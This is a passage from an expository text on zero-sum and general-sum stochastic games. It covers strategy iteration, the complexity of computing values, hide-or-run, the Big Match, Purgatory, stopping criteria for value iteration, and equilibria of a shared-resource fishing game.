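1. Work out the column player's best reply, and record what the row player's strategy earns against it from each state.
2. Use these numbers as the future values in each state's one-shot game, and give the row player an optimal mixture for each of those games.

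The first step is to solve a Markov decision process. The row player's guarantee never falls from one round to the next, and it rises at least as much as it would in one step of value iteration from the same values. In the interception game, if the attacker starts by choosing each route with probability 0.5, the defender's best reply is to guard L, in that round and every later one. Guarding L ends play at once, so the attacker's guarantees are 0.5, 0.592, 0.605 and so on, the same as in value iteration.

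In a Markov decision process or a turn-based game, strategy iteration eventually reaches an exact solution, because there are finitely many pure stationary strategies and every round finds a better one until none is left. With simultaneous moves, strategy iteration may never finish. In the interception game, it produces only rational probabilities, so it never reaches the optimal probability, which involves √4.81 and is irrational.

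Even when the process is guaranteed to finish, it can take very long. For a single agent with a fixed discount factor, policy iteration needs a number of arithmetic operations that is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. With two players, the running time depends more on how improvements are chosen. *A Common Exponential Lower Bound for Dantzig and Modified Simplex* (2026) gives an exponential lower bound for two ways of choosing them, both modelled on the simplex method for linear programming, in discounted games without chance moves.

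Such bad cases may disappear when the payoffs change slightly. *Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration* (2026) studies deterministic, turn-based games whose payoffs have been slightly perturbed at random. According to Soleymani and Farina, this line of work provides polynomial-time guarantees on any graph. These guarantees do not cover games with simultaneous moves.

### Computing exact values

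The value of the interception game is irrational, even though all the numbers in its rules are rational. This cannot happen in either of the simpler models. A one-shot zero-sum game with rational payoffs has a rational value because a linear program with rational data has a rational solution. A Markov decision process with rational data has rational values because some pure stationary strategy is optimal and its values solve linear equations. When opponents move simultaneously, the optimal mixture depends on the future value, which itself depends on the mixture. In the interception game this produces a quadratic equation, and larger games can produce polynomials of much higher degree.

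Attia and Oliu-Barton found a way to describe the value from one starting state without solving for the others. For any pair of pure stationary strategies, the expected payoff is a ratio N/D of two determinants. For a trial number z, we make a table with a row for each of one player's pure stationary strategies and a column for each of the other's, and enter N − zD in each cell. The value of the stochastic game is the only z for which this table has value 0. If we leave out a common factor, the table for the interception game is

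| | Defender always guards L | Defender always guards R |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker always takes L | −z | 1 − 0.1z |
| Attacker always takes R | 1 − z | −z |

Its value is 0 when z² = (1 − 0.1z)(1 − z), the same quadratic equation as before. Filling the table with the ratios 0, 10, 1 and 0 would be a mistake. That one-shot game has value 10/11, or about 0.909, but its players are stuck with their first choices, whereas a real defender who has just missed an attack on L can guard L next time.

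The table's value is positive when z is too low and negative when z is too high, so we can approximate the answer by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. The drawback is the size of the table. In a game with 30 states and two actions per player in each state, each player has 2³⁰ pure stationary strategies, more than a billion.

Since we cannot write an irrational value as a fraction, computer scientists usually study a yes-or-no version of the exact problem, which is to decide whether the value is above a given threshold. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* describes a simple kind of proof that the answer is yes. The proof consists of a stationary strategy for the row player and a number for each state. Whatever the opponent does at the current stage, the payoff now plus the discounted average of the next states' numbers must be at least the current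 state's number. The numbers are then lower bounds on the states' values.

We can bound the value of the interception game without solving a quadratic equation. To check 0.6 as a lower bound, suppose the attacker takes L with probability 0.4. The attacker then expects 0.6 if the defender guards L and 0.4 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.616 if the defender guards R. Both are at least 0.6, so the value is at least 0.6. To check 0.61 as an upper bound, suppose the defender guards L with probability 0.61. The attacker then expects 0.61 from taking R and 0.39 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.61), or about 0.604, from taking L. Neither exceeds 0.61, so the value is at most 0.61.

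The numbers in such a proof may need more digits as the threshold gets closer to the value. If we allow any real numbers, regardless of how many digits they need, the threshold question becomes whether some real numbers satisfy a list of polynomial inequalities. This problem is called the existential theory of the reals, and it can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly in exponential time. An OpenAI manuscript in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) places a broader class of statements about real numbers in the counting hierarchy, a family of complexity classes whose problems can also be solved with polynomial memory.

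No one has found a polynomial-time method for the exact problem, partly because values can involve square roots. Suppose a chance move first sends the players to one of many games like the interception game, each with different payoffs. The overall value is then a discounted average of numbers that each contain a square root. Deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given number is a classical problem. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* describes it as a long-standing open question whether this problem belongs to NP, the class of problems whose yes-answers have short, quickly checkable proofs.

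### How hard it is to approximate values

Approximation is easy if the discount factor is fixed. The number of steps in value iteration then grows only with the number of digits of accuracy we want, and each step requires solving one linear program per state.

When the discount factor is part of the input, a polynomial-time algorithm must run in time polynomial in the number of digits used to write it. The bound on the number of value-iteration steps can be exponential in that number. For example, δ = 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰ can be written with about a hundred binary digits, but the bound is then more than 2¹⁰⁰.

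Several results suggest that the problem is not among the hardest of its kind. Garrido-Merchán reports that Etessami and Yannakakis placed it in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution, in 2010. PPAD also contains the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium in a one-shot game. Later work placed approximation in UEOPL, a smaller class that fits the problem because Shapley's equation has only one solution.

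*The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* allows discount factors even closer to 1, such as 1 − 2^(−2^B), which would take exponentially many digits to write out. It shows that approximate values still have short proofs that can be checked quickly. Each proof consists of strategies and upper and lower bounds like those in the interception example. To keep the proofs short, Asadi and Chatterjee write each number as a sum of a few signed powers of two. For example, 1/2 − 2^(−2^B) takes two terms, although its ordinary binary expansion has about 2^B digits. The result does not provide a fast way to find these proofs.

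Two properties of the Shapley operator might help us find the values faster. One is monotonicity, meaning that raising the estimated future values never lowers the new estimates. Alfred Tarski's 1955 theorem guarantees that every monotone function on a suitable grid leaves some point unchanged. To apply the theorem, we round the values of the k states to n levels, where n is typically exponential in the size of the input.

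*The Mystery Deepens* (Chen, Li and Yannakakis, 2026) showed how to find such a point for k = 4 with a number of function evaluations proportional to (log n)². For larger k, the exponent in its bound grows roughly like k/3. Later that year, *Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduced the exponent to about log k. It also proved that an algorithm that can only evaluate an unknown monotone function cannot do fundamentally better, and in particular needs more than polynomially many evaluations. A polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic games must therefore use some property besides monotonicity.

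With the other property, contraction, a small number of evaluations is enough. Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026), in *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points*, recall their earlier method, which finds estimates that one application of the operator changes by at most ε. The number of evaluations it needs is proportional to k log(1/ε), however close δ is to 1, but deciding where to evaluate next could take time exponential in k.

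Their decomposition theorem splits the k coordinates into two groups. An outer algorithm searches over one group, and for each point it tries, an inner algorithm solves for the other group. The inner solutions have to be chosen so that the outer algorithm's problem stays consistent. Feodorov and Haslebacher used this theorem to reduce the exponent in the running time from about k to about √k.

Soleymani and Farina reduced the exponent further, to the order of (log k)². Their algorithm starts with a cube that contains the solution, with one dimension per state. In each round, it finds a face in every dimension that it can push inwards while keeping the solution inside, and this shrinks each side of the cube by an eighth. To find these faces, it solves problems with half as many dimensions. Their answers are reliable only when the solution is extremely close to a face, so the algorithm combines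 many answers by majority vote.

The running time is quasipolynomial, so it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The algorithm approximates the values of Shapley's games with simultaneous moves. It solves turn-based discounted games exactly, because their values are rational and a close enough approximation identifies them. *OpenAI Math Collection* also lists quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games, which an OpenAI model found at about the same time. Soleymani and Farina note that those algorithms rely on the special structure of the games, including monotonicity, whereas theirs works for any contraction of this kind.

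It is not known whether discounted games can be solved in polynomial time, even when they are turn-based. According to *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025), finding optimal strategies in turn-based discounted games is equivalent to solving simple stochastic games, which the computer scientist Anne Condon introduced and for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known. A polynomial-time method for approximating the values of Shapley's games would also solve simple stochastic games.

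## Long-run averages and reaching a goal without discounting

With a discount factor of 0.9, all the stages after the hundredth together carry less than 0.003% of the total weight. This suits a fishing crew that might leave the lake any year, but it is much less suitable for a server that handles thousands of requests a second. A drone operator who only wants to know whether the drone will arrive needs a different measure. Two standard measures do not use discounting.

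The long-run average payoff of a play is the limit of the average payoff over the first k stages as k grows. This limit may not exist. If a player gets 1 for one stage, 0 for two, 1 for four, 0 for eight and so on, the average keeps moving between about 1/3 and 2/3. The usual definition takes the lower end of this range, here 1/3. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* notes that taking the upper end instead would not change the value of any game.

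Under a reachability objective, the first player receives 1 if play ever enters a given set of target states and 0 otherwise, so the expected payoff is the probability of reaching the set. The opponent has the safety objective of keeping play outside the set.

The long-run average is the natural choice for a process that runs for a very long time and whose stages all matter equally. It gives no weight to any finite number of stages. If both players in the shared-resource game restrain with probability 0.8, each averages 0.5696 in the long run, and the benefit of starting with a rich resource disappears. Reachability fits tasks in which only success counts. It also ignores time, so a drone arriving in the ten-millionth stage counts as much as one arriving in the tenth. Reachability is a special case of the average in which the target states are absorbing and the payoff is 1 at every stage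 there and 0 everywhere else.

Without a discount factor, Shapley's equation can have more than one solution. For a reachability game it becomes V(s) = val { Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′) }, with V = 1 at the target. At any other state that play never leaves, this reduces to V(s) = V(s), which any number satisfies. The true values are the smallest solution, but finding them and matching strategies is harder than in the discounted case.

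### A value that no strategy achieves

De Alfaro and colleagues adapted the game hide-or-run from a 1981 paper by Kumar and Shiau. A runner behind a small hill wants to get home, and an opponent with a single snowball wants to hit the runner on the way. Both players choose their moves simultaneously in each round.

| | Opponent throws | Opponent waits |
|---|---|---|
| Runner runs | runner is hit and loses | runner gets home |
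| Runner hides | snowball is gone, runner gets home | another round |

Suppose the runner runs with probability ε in every round. A snowball thrown in round n hits only if the runner hides in the first n − 1 rounds and then runs, which has probability ε(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹. This probability is at most ε. If the opponent never throws, the runner eventually gets home with probability 1. The runner therefore wins with probability at least 1 − ε whatever the opponent does, and since ε can be as small as we like, the value of the game is 1.

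Yet no strategy wins with probability 1. A runner who never runs stays behind the hill forever if the opponent keeps waiting. With any other strategy, there is a first round in which the runner might run, and an opponent who throws in exactly that round has a chance of hitting the runner.

The opponent even has a single strategy that gives every strategy of the runner some chance of failing. The opponent throws with probability 1/4 in the first round and halves the probability in each later round. Running is then risky in every round. Hiding forever is also risky, because there is a probability of about 0.58 that the snowball never comes. This strategy requires the opponent to count the rounds. An opponent who throws with the same positive probability each round is certain to throw eventually, so the runner can hide until then.

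De Alfaro and colleagues call a state "limit-sure" if the player can bring the probability of success as close to 1 as desired, and "almost-sure" if some strategy makes it exactly 1, as in Left-or-Right. Chatterjee and Henzinger point out that the two notions coincide in turn-based games, so the difference comes from simultaneous moves. We can find all the states of either kind in quadratic time from the list of possible transitions, without knowing their exact probabilities.

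Against an opponent who always waits, a runner who wants to win with probability 99% needs 100 rounds on average to get home, and one who wants 99.9% needs 1,000. Hide-or-run also shows why playing well in each state's one-shot game is no longer enough. If another round is worth V = 1, hiding is the only choice that guarantees 1 in the one-shot game. But a runner who always hides never gets home if the opponent keeps waiting.

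### The Big Match

For reachability, a stationary strategy can come as close to the value as we like. Stationary strategies can't always do this for long-run averages, and the standard example is the Big Match, which Gillette published in 1957. At every stage, the column player picks 0 or 1 and the row player tries to guess which. The row player gets 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The first time the row player guesses 1, the payoff of that stage repeats at every later stage.

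| | Column picks 0 | Column picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Row guesses 0 | 1, play continues | 0, play continues |
| Row guesses 1 | 0 for ever | 1 for ever |

The column player can hold the row player to an expected average of 1/2 by tossing a fair coin at every stage. Blackwell and Ferguson showed in 1968 that the row player can guarantee an expected average arbitrarily close to 1/2.

No stationary strategy guarantees the row player an average above 0. If the row player never guesses 1, the column player picks 1 every time and the average is 0. If the row player guesses 1 with some fixed positive probability, the column player picks 0 every time. The row player eventually guesses 1 and is wrong, so the average is again 0.

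Letting the probability depend on the stage number doesn't help. The column player can pick 0 until the chance that the row player will guess 1 at some later stage is below 1%, and then switch to 1 permanently. The row player's expected average payoff is then below 0.01.

In Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy, the row player reacts to the column player's past choices by keeping a credit m. The credit starts at some whole number N, rises by 1 whenever the column player picks 0 and falls by 1 whenever the column player picks 1. With credit m, the row player guesses 1 with probability 1/(m + 1)², and so guesses 1 for certain at credit 0. As guesses of 0 keep turning out right, the row player becomes less and less likely to risk the final guess of 1. The row player becomes more likely to risk it when the column player has been picking 1 a lot, since the column player may well do so again.

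If a correct final guess scores 1, a wrong one scores 0 and never making one scores 1/2, then the expected score from credit m is at least g(m) = m/(2(m + 1)), whatever the column player does. For m = 4, g(m) is 0.4 and the probability of guessing 1 is 1/25.

- If the column player picks 1, the row player wins for good with probability 0.04 and otherwise has credit 3, where g is 0.375. The expectation is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.375 = 0.4.
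- If the column player picks 0, the row player loses for good with probability 0.04 and otherwise has credit 5, where g is 5/12. The expectation is 0.96 × 5/12 = 0.4.

The two cases balance for every m above 0, so the column player cannot lower the expected score at any stage. The column player also learns nothing during play, because play continues only while the row player guesses 0.

Endless play can be scored as 1/2 because the credit never falls below 0 while play continues. The column player's 1s therefore never outnumber the 0s by more than N, and in the long run at least half of the row player's guesses are correct. This guarantees the row player an expected average of at least N/(2(N + 1)), which is 0.4 for N = 4 and 0.495 for N = 99, though no strategy guarantees exactly 1/2.

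The credit has no upper limit, so this strategy needs infinite memory. It also requires the row player to see the column player's picks or infer them from the payoffs, which players of a discounted game don't need to do. Without that information, the row player could base decisions only on the stage number. Sorin notes that, in the general theory of long zero-sum games, results like this one hold only if players know their payoffs.

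### One value for all long games

In the discounted Big Match, with payoffs scaled by 1 − δ, Shapley's equation gives a value of 1/2 for every discount factor δ. The row player's optimal strategy is to guess 1 at every stage with probability (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which is 1/101 when δ = 0.99.

This row player's strategy does poorly when play lasts longer than the discount factor suggests. Against a column player who always picks 0, the row player makes 100 correct guesses on average before the fatal one, which gives an average payoff of 0.01 over 10,000 stages. For patient players, we can therefore ask separately whether the discounted values converge as δ approaches 1 and whether any one strategy does well in all sufficiently long games.

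Bewley and Kohlberg proved in 1976 that the discounted values converge as δ approaches 1. In a finite game, Shapley's equation can be written as a set of polynomial equations and inequalities in δ, the values and the players' probabilities. A theorem of Tarski and Seidenberg then implies that each value, as a function of δ, consists of finitely many algebraic pieces, so it cannot oscillate forever as δ approaches 1.

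In hide-or-run, the discounted value approaches its limit slowly as δ approaches 1. If the runner gets 1 at every stage after reaching safety, the scaled discounted value V satisfies V = δ/(2 − V), which gives V = 1 − √(1 − δ). V is 0.9 when δ = 0.99 and reaches 0.99 only when δ = 0.9999. Square roots like this are typical of stochastic games, whose values near δ = 1 can depend on fractional powers of 1 − δ and so can converge much more slowly than δ itself.

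In the early 1980s Mertens and Neyman answered the second question by proving that every finite zero-sum stochastic game has what is now called a uniform value v. For any ε > 0, the first player has a single strategy that guarantees an expected average payoff of at least v − ε in every sufficiently long game, and the second player has a single strategy that keeps that average to at most v + ε. The players therefore do not have to know how long the game will last, provided it is long enough. Sorin shows that a uniform value must equal both the limit of the discounted values and the limit of the values of games of finite length as these get longer.

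Their strategy generalises the credit in the Big Match. The player keeps a running record of payoffs compared with the value and, at each stage, plays the optimal mixture for some discounted game. The discount factor moves closer to 1 after good payoffs and away from 1 after bad ones, so the player is more patient when ahead than when behind. Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy fits this description exactly, because at credit m above 0 its probability of guessing 1 is the optimal one for δ = 1 − 1/(m(m + 2)).

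Attia and Oliu-Barton review later work on how robust this value is. In one result, when very patient discounting players play optimally, the expected average payoff is close to v over any block of consecutive stages of length comparable to 1/(1 − δ), so payoffs are not concentrated early or late. The theory needs finitely many actions. Vigeral constructed a game with infinitely many actions and continuous payoffs and transitions whose discounted values do not converge.

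### The formula of Attia and Oliu-Barton

The proofs of Bewley and Kohlberg and of Mertens and Neyman show that the value exists but give no direct way to calculate it. Attia and Oliu-Barton found one nearly 40 years later by taking the limit of their formula for discounted values. In that formula, the discounted value is the trial number z for which a table of pure stationary strategies has value 0.

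Write λ for 1 − δ. The Big Match has three states, counting the two absorbing ones, and after we take out a common factor of λ² its table is

| | Column always picks 0 | Column always picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Row always guesses 0 | λ(1 − z) | −λz |
| Row always guesses 1 | −z | 1 − z |

For z between 0 and 1, the value of this table is λ(1 − 2z)/(1 + λ). As λ goes to 0, this value goes to 0 for every z, so the limit is uninformative. Attia and Oliu-Barton therefore divide the value of the full table by λⁿ before taking the limit, where n is the number of states. In the Big Match, this cancels the common factor and the remaining λ, and the limit is F(z) = 1 − 2z.

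They prove that this limit F(z) exists for every finite game and every z, although it may be infinite, and that the value of the game is the only point at which F changes from positive to negative. Here that point is 1/2. The limit exists because, for small enough λ, the value of the table is a ratio of two polynomials in λ. This also gives an elementary proof that discounted values converge.

As in the discounted case, we can compute the value by repeatedly halving an interval, and the table grows exponentially with the number of states. When λ is below an explicit bound, the table's value has the same sign as F, so we don't have to take the limit.

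### Purgatory and very small probabilities

Another way to compute a reachability value would be to write down a good stationary strategy and check it. Purgatory, a family of games that Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen studied in 2009, shows a problem with this approach. Each game amounts to a series of hide-or-run games played on n terraces, which the runner has to climb. The players have the same choices on each terrace as before, but the outcomes that used to get the runner home now move the runner up one terrace. The runner wins by leaving the top terrace and still loses if hit. If the runner hides and the opponent waits, the runner goes back to the bottom terrace.

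The value is 1 for any number of terraces, but the runner must run with a much lower probability on the lower ones. Suppose there are two terraces and the runner runs with probability 0.1 on each. The opponent's best reply is to throw on the lower terrace and wait on the upper one. The runner usually survives the throw but then usually hides on the upper terrace, falls back to the bottom and faces another throw, so the probability of winning is only 0.47. Reducing the probability of running on the lower terrace to 0.01 raises the runner's guaranteed probability of winning to 0.89.

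In general, to win with probability about 1 − ε, the runner can run with probability ε on the top terrace, and on each lower terrace with probability ε times the product of the probabilities on all the terraces above. From the top down, these probabilities are ε, ε², ε⁴, ε⁸ and so on. With seven terraces and ε = 0.1, the probability on the bottom terrace is 10⁻⁶⁴. An opponent who always waits would keep this runner climbing for about 10¹²⁷ rounds on average.

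Such probabilities are unavoidable. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* summarises earlier results showing that near-optimal stationary strategies for reachability can require probabilities that are doubly exponentially small in the size of the game. Writing such a number in ordinary notation takes exponentially many digits.

Value iteration has the same problem. Starting from 0, its estimate after k steps is the highest probability of success that the player can guarantee within k rounds. In hide-or-run, each step replaces V with 1/(2 − V), so the estimates are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and in general k/(k + 1). Reducing the error below 0.01 takes 100 steps. With two terraces it takes more than 300,000, because close to the solution each step reduces the error x by only about x⁴. The worst-case number of steps is doubly exponential in the number of states.

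### Knowing when to stop

Slow convergence would be less of a problem if we knew how large the remaining error was. The error bound for discounted games is no help, because its factor 1/(1 − δ) becomes infinite without discounting. Many programs stop when the estimates barely change between updates, and He and Parker still use the largest relative change as their stopping test in work from January 2026. In hide-or-run, a threshold of 0.001 stops the calculation after 32 steps with an estimate of 0.970, which has an error of 0.030, thirty times the threshold.

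One remedy is to compute upper bounds alongside the lower ones and stop when they are close. Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger (2025) showed how to do this correctly in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games*. An earlier attempt, from 2009, sometimes produced "upper bounds" below the true value, and another, from 2019, did not always converge.

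Their running example is hide-or-run on slippery ground. If the runner runs while the opponent waits, the runner now gets home, falls and gets wet, or stays put, each with probability 1/3. Given an upper bound U on the runner's chances, the next step of value iteration solves this table:

| | Opponent throws | Opponent waits |
|---|---|---|
| Runner runs | 0 | (1 + U)/3 |
| Runner hides | 1 | U |

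The true value is 1/2, the solution of V = (1 + V)/3. But if we start from U = 1, hiding guarantees 1 in the table, so the new bound is also 1 and never improves. This is circular, because hiding guarantees 1 only if another round is worth 1, which we assumed by setting U = 1.

This can happen only in an end component, a set of states where the two players could keep play forever by cooperating. Some end components cause no trouble. For example, if we swap the two entries in the "throws" column, the runner's best choice is to run, which might leave the component whatever the opponent does, and the upper bounds fall on their own to 2/3, 5/9 and on towards 1/2. Grobelna and colleagues call an end component "bloated" if, in each of its states, the player has a locally optimal strategy that lets the opponent keep play inside, and every strategy that might leave regardless of the opponent's choice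 is worse.

In the first step of the example, running with probability ε guarantees 1 − ε in the table, so such strategies come arbitrarily close to what hiding guarantees without matching it. The 2019 attempt did not account for this because it compared single actions rather than strategies.

Each round of the repaired method works as follows:

1. Update the lower and upper bounds by ordinary value iteration.
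2. Find the bloated end components under the current upper bounds.
3. In each of their states, cut the table down to the player's actions that can lead out, against the opponent's replies that would otherwise keep play inside. The value of this smaller table is the state's exit value.
4. Find the best exit value in the component, and lower the upper bound of every state in the component to that number if it was higher.
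5. Set aside the states with the best exit and repeat steps 2 to 4 on what remains.
6. Stop if every upper bound is within ε of its lower bound. Otherwise start the next round.

Step 3 relies on the idea behind hide-or-run. The player hides almost all the time, so the opponent has to keep waiting, and runs with a tiny probability in each round. The player can therefore hope for the entry for running against waiting, (1 + U)/3. Starting from U = 1, the repaired bounds are 2/3, 5/9 and so on, each a third as far from 1/2 as the one before.

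| Round | Lower bound | Upper bound, unrepaired | Upper bound, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.357 | 1 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 0.413 | 1 | 0.519 |
| 9 | 0.493 | 1 | 0.500 |

With ε = 0.01, the method stops after round 9.

Step 5 is necessary because some states in a component may be unable to reach its best exit. In a three-state example, Grobelna and colleagues start with an upper bound of 1 for each state. The best exit has a value of 0.9, so all three bounds fall to 0.9. They then set aside the state with that exit, and the best exit for the other two has a value of 0.7. After they set aside one of these two, the last state has only an exit with a value of 0.2. The first round therefore ends with bounds of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. The next round lowers the 0.9 to 0.45 because that state's exit leads to the other two states, whose bounds are now lower.

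Grobelna and colleagues prove that the upper bounds never fall below the true values, that both sets of bounds converge to those values, and that the method stops for every ε > 0. Interrupting it early still gives a correct interval. The same method handles safety objectives, because the best probabilities of reaching a target and of avoiding it add up to 1.

The proof does not make value iteration faster in the worst case. In Purgatory, the upper bound of 1 is correct from the start, and the algorithm spends all its time raising the lower bound. Grobelna and colleagues also left extending the model checker PRISM-games with an efficient implementation to future work, so the 2025 paper does not establish how much computation the repairs add on typical games.

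### How hard undiscounted games are

Approximating the value is easier in theory than these examples suggest. Frederiksen and Miltersen showed in 2013 that near-optimal strategies for reachability can be written compactly in a floating-point format, which keeps very small numbers short. Checking that such a strategy is near-optimal still seemed to require solving another hard problem, in NP.

*The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* removed that requirement in November 2026, for long-run averages as well as reachability. A near-optimal strategy for the long-run average may need infinite memory, in which case no finite table can describe it. The proof replaces the average with a discounted payoff whose discount factor can be as close to 1 as 1 − 2^(−2^B). This changes the value very little and restores optimal stationary strategies, so the short proofs for such discount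 factors apply. Approximation is therefore in TFNP, the class of search problems that always have a solution and whose solutions we can check in polynomial time.

The exact threshold problem is harder. The same paper shows that it is at least as hard as PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether the final result of a short program is positive. The program starts from 0 and 1 and can only add, subtract and multiply. Running it is impractical in general, because starting from 2 and squaring k times gives 2^(2^k), which has exponentially many digits.

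The proof builds a game that carries out the arithmetic. Each number in the program becomes a ratio of two quantities. Each quantity is the probability of reaching one absorbing state minus the probability of reaching another, under optimal play. Some states negate a quantity and others average two of them. The proof also introduces a new kind of state, in which both players randomise and whose quantity is the product of two others, divided by 8. The result holds even if no transition is random and each player has only two actions. In the other direction, the paper reduces both the yes-answers and the no-answers to the existential theory of the reals, whereas earlier work on long-run averages had shown only that polynomial memory is enough.

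Turn-based games are easier. The algorithm of Soleymani and Farina finds their exact undiscounted values in quasipolynomial time, because a discount factor δ with polynomially many digits is close enough to 1. The algorithm's running time depends on the logarithm of 1/(1 − δ). With simultaneous moves and δ = 1 − 2^(−2^B), that logarithm is exponential in B, so the bound is no longer quasipolynomial.

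## Equilibria when interests partly agree

In a zero-sum game, a player who secures the value has done as well as anyone can against a competent opponent. In the shared-resource game, the most a player can guarantee is 0, by always overusing the resource, because an opponent who always overuses it prevents anything better. But two players who always show restraint each get 1 at every stage, for a discounted total of 10 when δ = 0.9. Securing a guaranteed payoff is therefore too modest a goal in a general-sum game like this one, and we have to ask which strategies are good replies to each other.

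### What counts as an equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium of a stochastic game, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, even to one that uses the whole history. In an ε-equilibrium, a player can gain at most ε from such a change.

Both definitions test the strategies only from the state where play starts. Suppose δ = 0.9 and both players in the shared-resource game restrain for certain when the resource is rich and with probability 0.5 when it is depleted. From the rich state, a player expects 10 by following this plan and at most 8.71 by overusing the resource once, so the plan is a Nash equilibrium if play starts there. From the depleted state, however, a player expects 7.23 by following the plan and 7.45 by restraining for certain until the resource recovers. This does not affect the equilibrium from the rich state, because play never reaches the depleted state when both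 players follow the plan.

A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such plans by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including those they would never produce. A Markov perfect equilibrium consists of stationary strategies that form a Nash equilibrium from every starting state. It is also subgame-perfect, because under stationary strategies the past affects the future only through the current state.

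Levy (2013), in *Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium*, gives two reasons why so much work on discounted games looks for stationary equilibria. First, players have the same options and preferences after any two histories that end in the same state, so arguably they should behave the same way after both. Second, stationary strategies are simple to carry out. They are still restrictive, because strategies that depend on past play can support many more outcomes.

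So far the players have randomised independently. In a correlated equilibrium, a device coordinates their choices. Suppose two crews arrive at the same fishing ground, and each can yield or press ahead.

| | Column yields | Column presses |
|---|---|---|
| Row yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Row presses | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If the crews randomise independently, there is only one equilibrium in which both mix. Each yields with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of about 4.67. The crews can do better if a device picks one of the three cells other than the bottom right, with equal probability, and tells each crew only its own action. A crew told to press knows that the other will yield, so it gets 7 by obeying and would get 6 by yielding. A crew told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or press, so it expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from pressing. Both therefore obey, and each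 has an expected payoff of 5.

Coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition than correlated equilibrium. It requires only that no player expects to gain by opting out before hearing the device's recommendation and choosing an action without it. In rock, paper, scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, a device could pick one of the three actions at random and recommend it to both players. If both follow it, they always draw and get 0. A player who opts out also expects 0, because the other player's action is equally likely to be any of the three, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player who hears "rock" knows that the other player heard it too and can win by playing paper.

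Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán notes that a common family of learning methods reaches only coarse correlated equilibria, although people often say it reaches correlated equilibria.

### Solving the shared-resource game

We first consider the Markov perfect equilibria of the shared-resource game at δ = 0.9 in which both players overuse a depleted resource. Once depleted, the resource never recovers, so each player gets 0 from then on. Neither player has a reason to deviate, since a player who restrains alone loses 1 and restores nothing.

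Let V be each player's expected payoff from the rich state. Adding discounted future payoffs to current ones gives the following one-shot game in that state:

| | Column restrains | Column overuses |
|---|---|---|
| Row restrains | 1 + 0.9V, 1 + 0.9V | −1, 2 |
| Row overuses | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the players expect V = 0, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Both overuse, and V is indeed 0. If they expect V = 10, the top left cell becomes 10, 10 and the game becomes a stag hunt. Restraint is then the best reply to restraint, and V = 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, as expected. The game the players face in this state therefore depends on what they expect to happen later, and both expectations are self-fulfilling.

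In another equilibrium, the players randomise. If the other player restrains with probability p, restraining yields 2p − 1 + 0.9pV and overusing yields 2p. A player randomises only if the two are equal, which requires 0.9pV = 1. Both actions are then worth 2p, so V = 2p. Combining the two equations gives 1.8p² = 1, so p is about 0.745 and V about 1.49.

| Probability of restraint when rich | Payoff from the rich state |
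|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 0.745 | 1.49 |
| 0 | 0 |

Full restraint is an equilibrium only if the players are patient enough. Restraint forever gives a player 1/(1 − δ), while overusing the rich resource once gives 2 and then nothing, so the condition is δ ≥ 1/2. Constant overuse is an equilibrium for every δ.

In the randomised equilibrium, each player restrains with probability 1/√(2δ), which falls from 0.745 to 0.711 as δ rises from 0.9 to 0.99. It falls because greater patience makes restraint more attractive, so the other player must restrain less often to keep a player indifferent. When δ is 0.9, the best reply to someone who restrains with probability 0.8 is to restrain for certain, as we saw earlier. Against someone who restrains with probability 0.7, overusing is better, with a payoff of 1.4 compared with 1.08 for restraint. Believing that the other player's probability of restraint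 is even slightly above or below 0.745 therefore pushes a player towards one of the two pure equilibria.

Mutual restraint in both states is not an equilibrium. It is worth 10 to each player from the rich state and 0.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2 from the depleted one. A player who overuses the rich resource once and then returns to restraint gets 2 + 0.9 × 9.2 = 10.28. The depletion reduces the deviating player's payoff by only 0.8, one stage later, because the other player helps to restore the resource immediately. More patience would not remove the incentive to deviate, since the immediate gain of 1 exceeds the later loss of 0.8δ for every δ below 1.

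Partial forgiveness can work, though. In two further equilibria, both players always restrain when the resource is rich and randomise when it is depleted, restraining with probability 0.132 or 0.701. A depleted resource is then worth 1.58 or 8.42 to each player. Even in the more forgiving case, overusing the rich resource yields at most 2 + 0.9 × 8.42, or about 9.57, which is less than 10. There are therefore five symmetric stationary equilibria in total.

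Equilibrium analysis therefore only partly predicts what players will do. It rules out unconditional restraint and shows that restraint in the rich state requires δ of at least 1/2, but it does not determine whether two players with δ = 0.9 will end up with 10 each or with nothing. A policy that made fishing crews more patient, raising δ from 0.4 to 0.9, would make lasting restraint possible without making constant overuse any less stable. To predict which equilibrium occurs, we need information from outside the model, such as how the crews behaved last year or whether they can talk to each other. Some verification software avoids this problem by looking for an equilibrium with the highest total payoff. This is reasonable for a designer who can program all the players, but it does not predict what independent players will do.

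### Why discounted games have stationary equilibria

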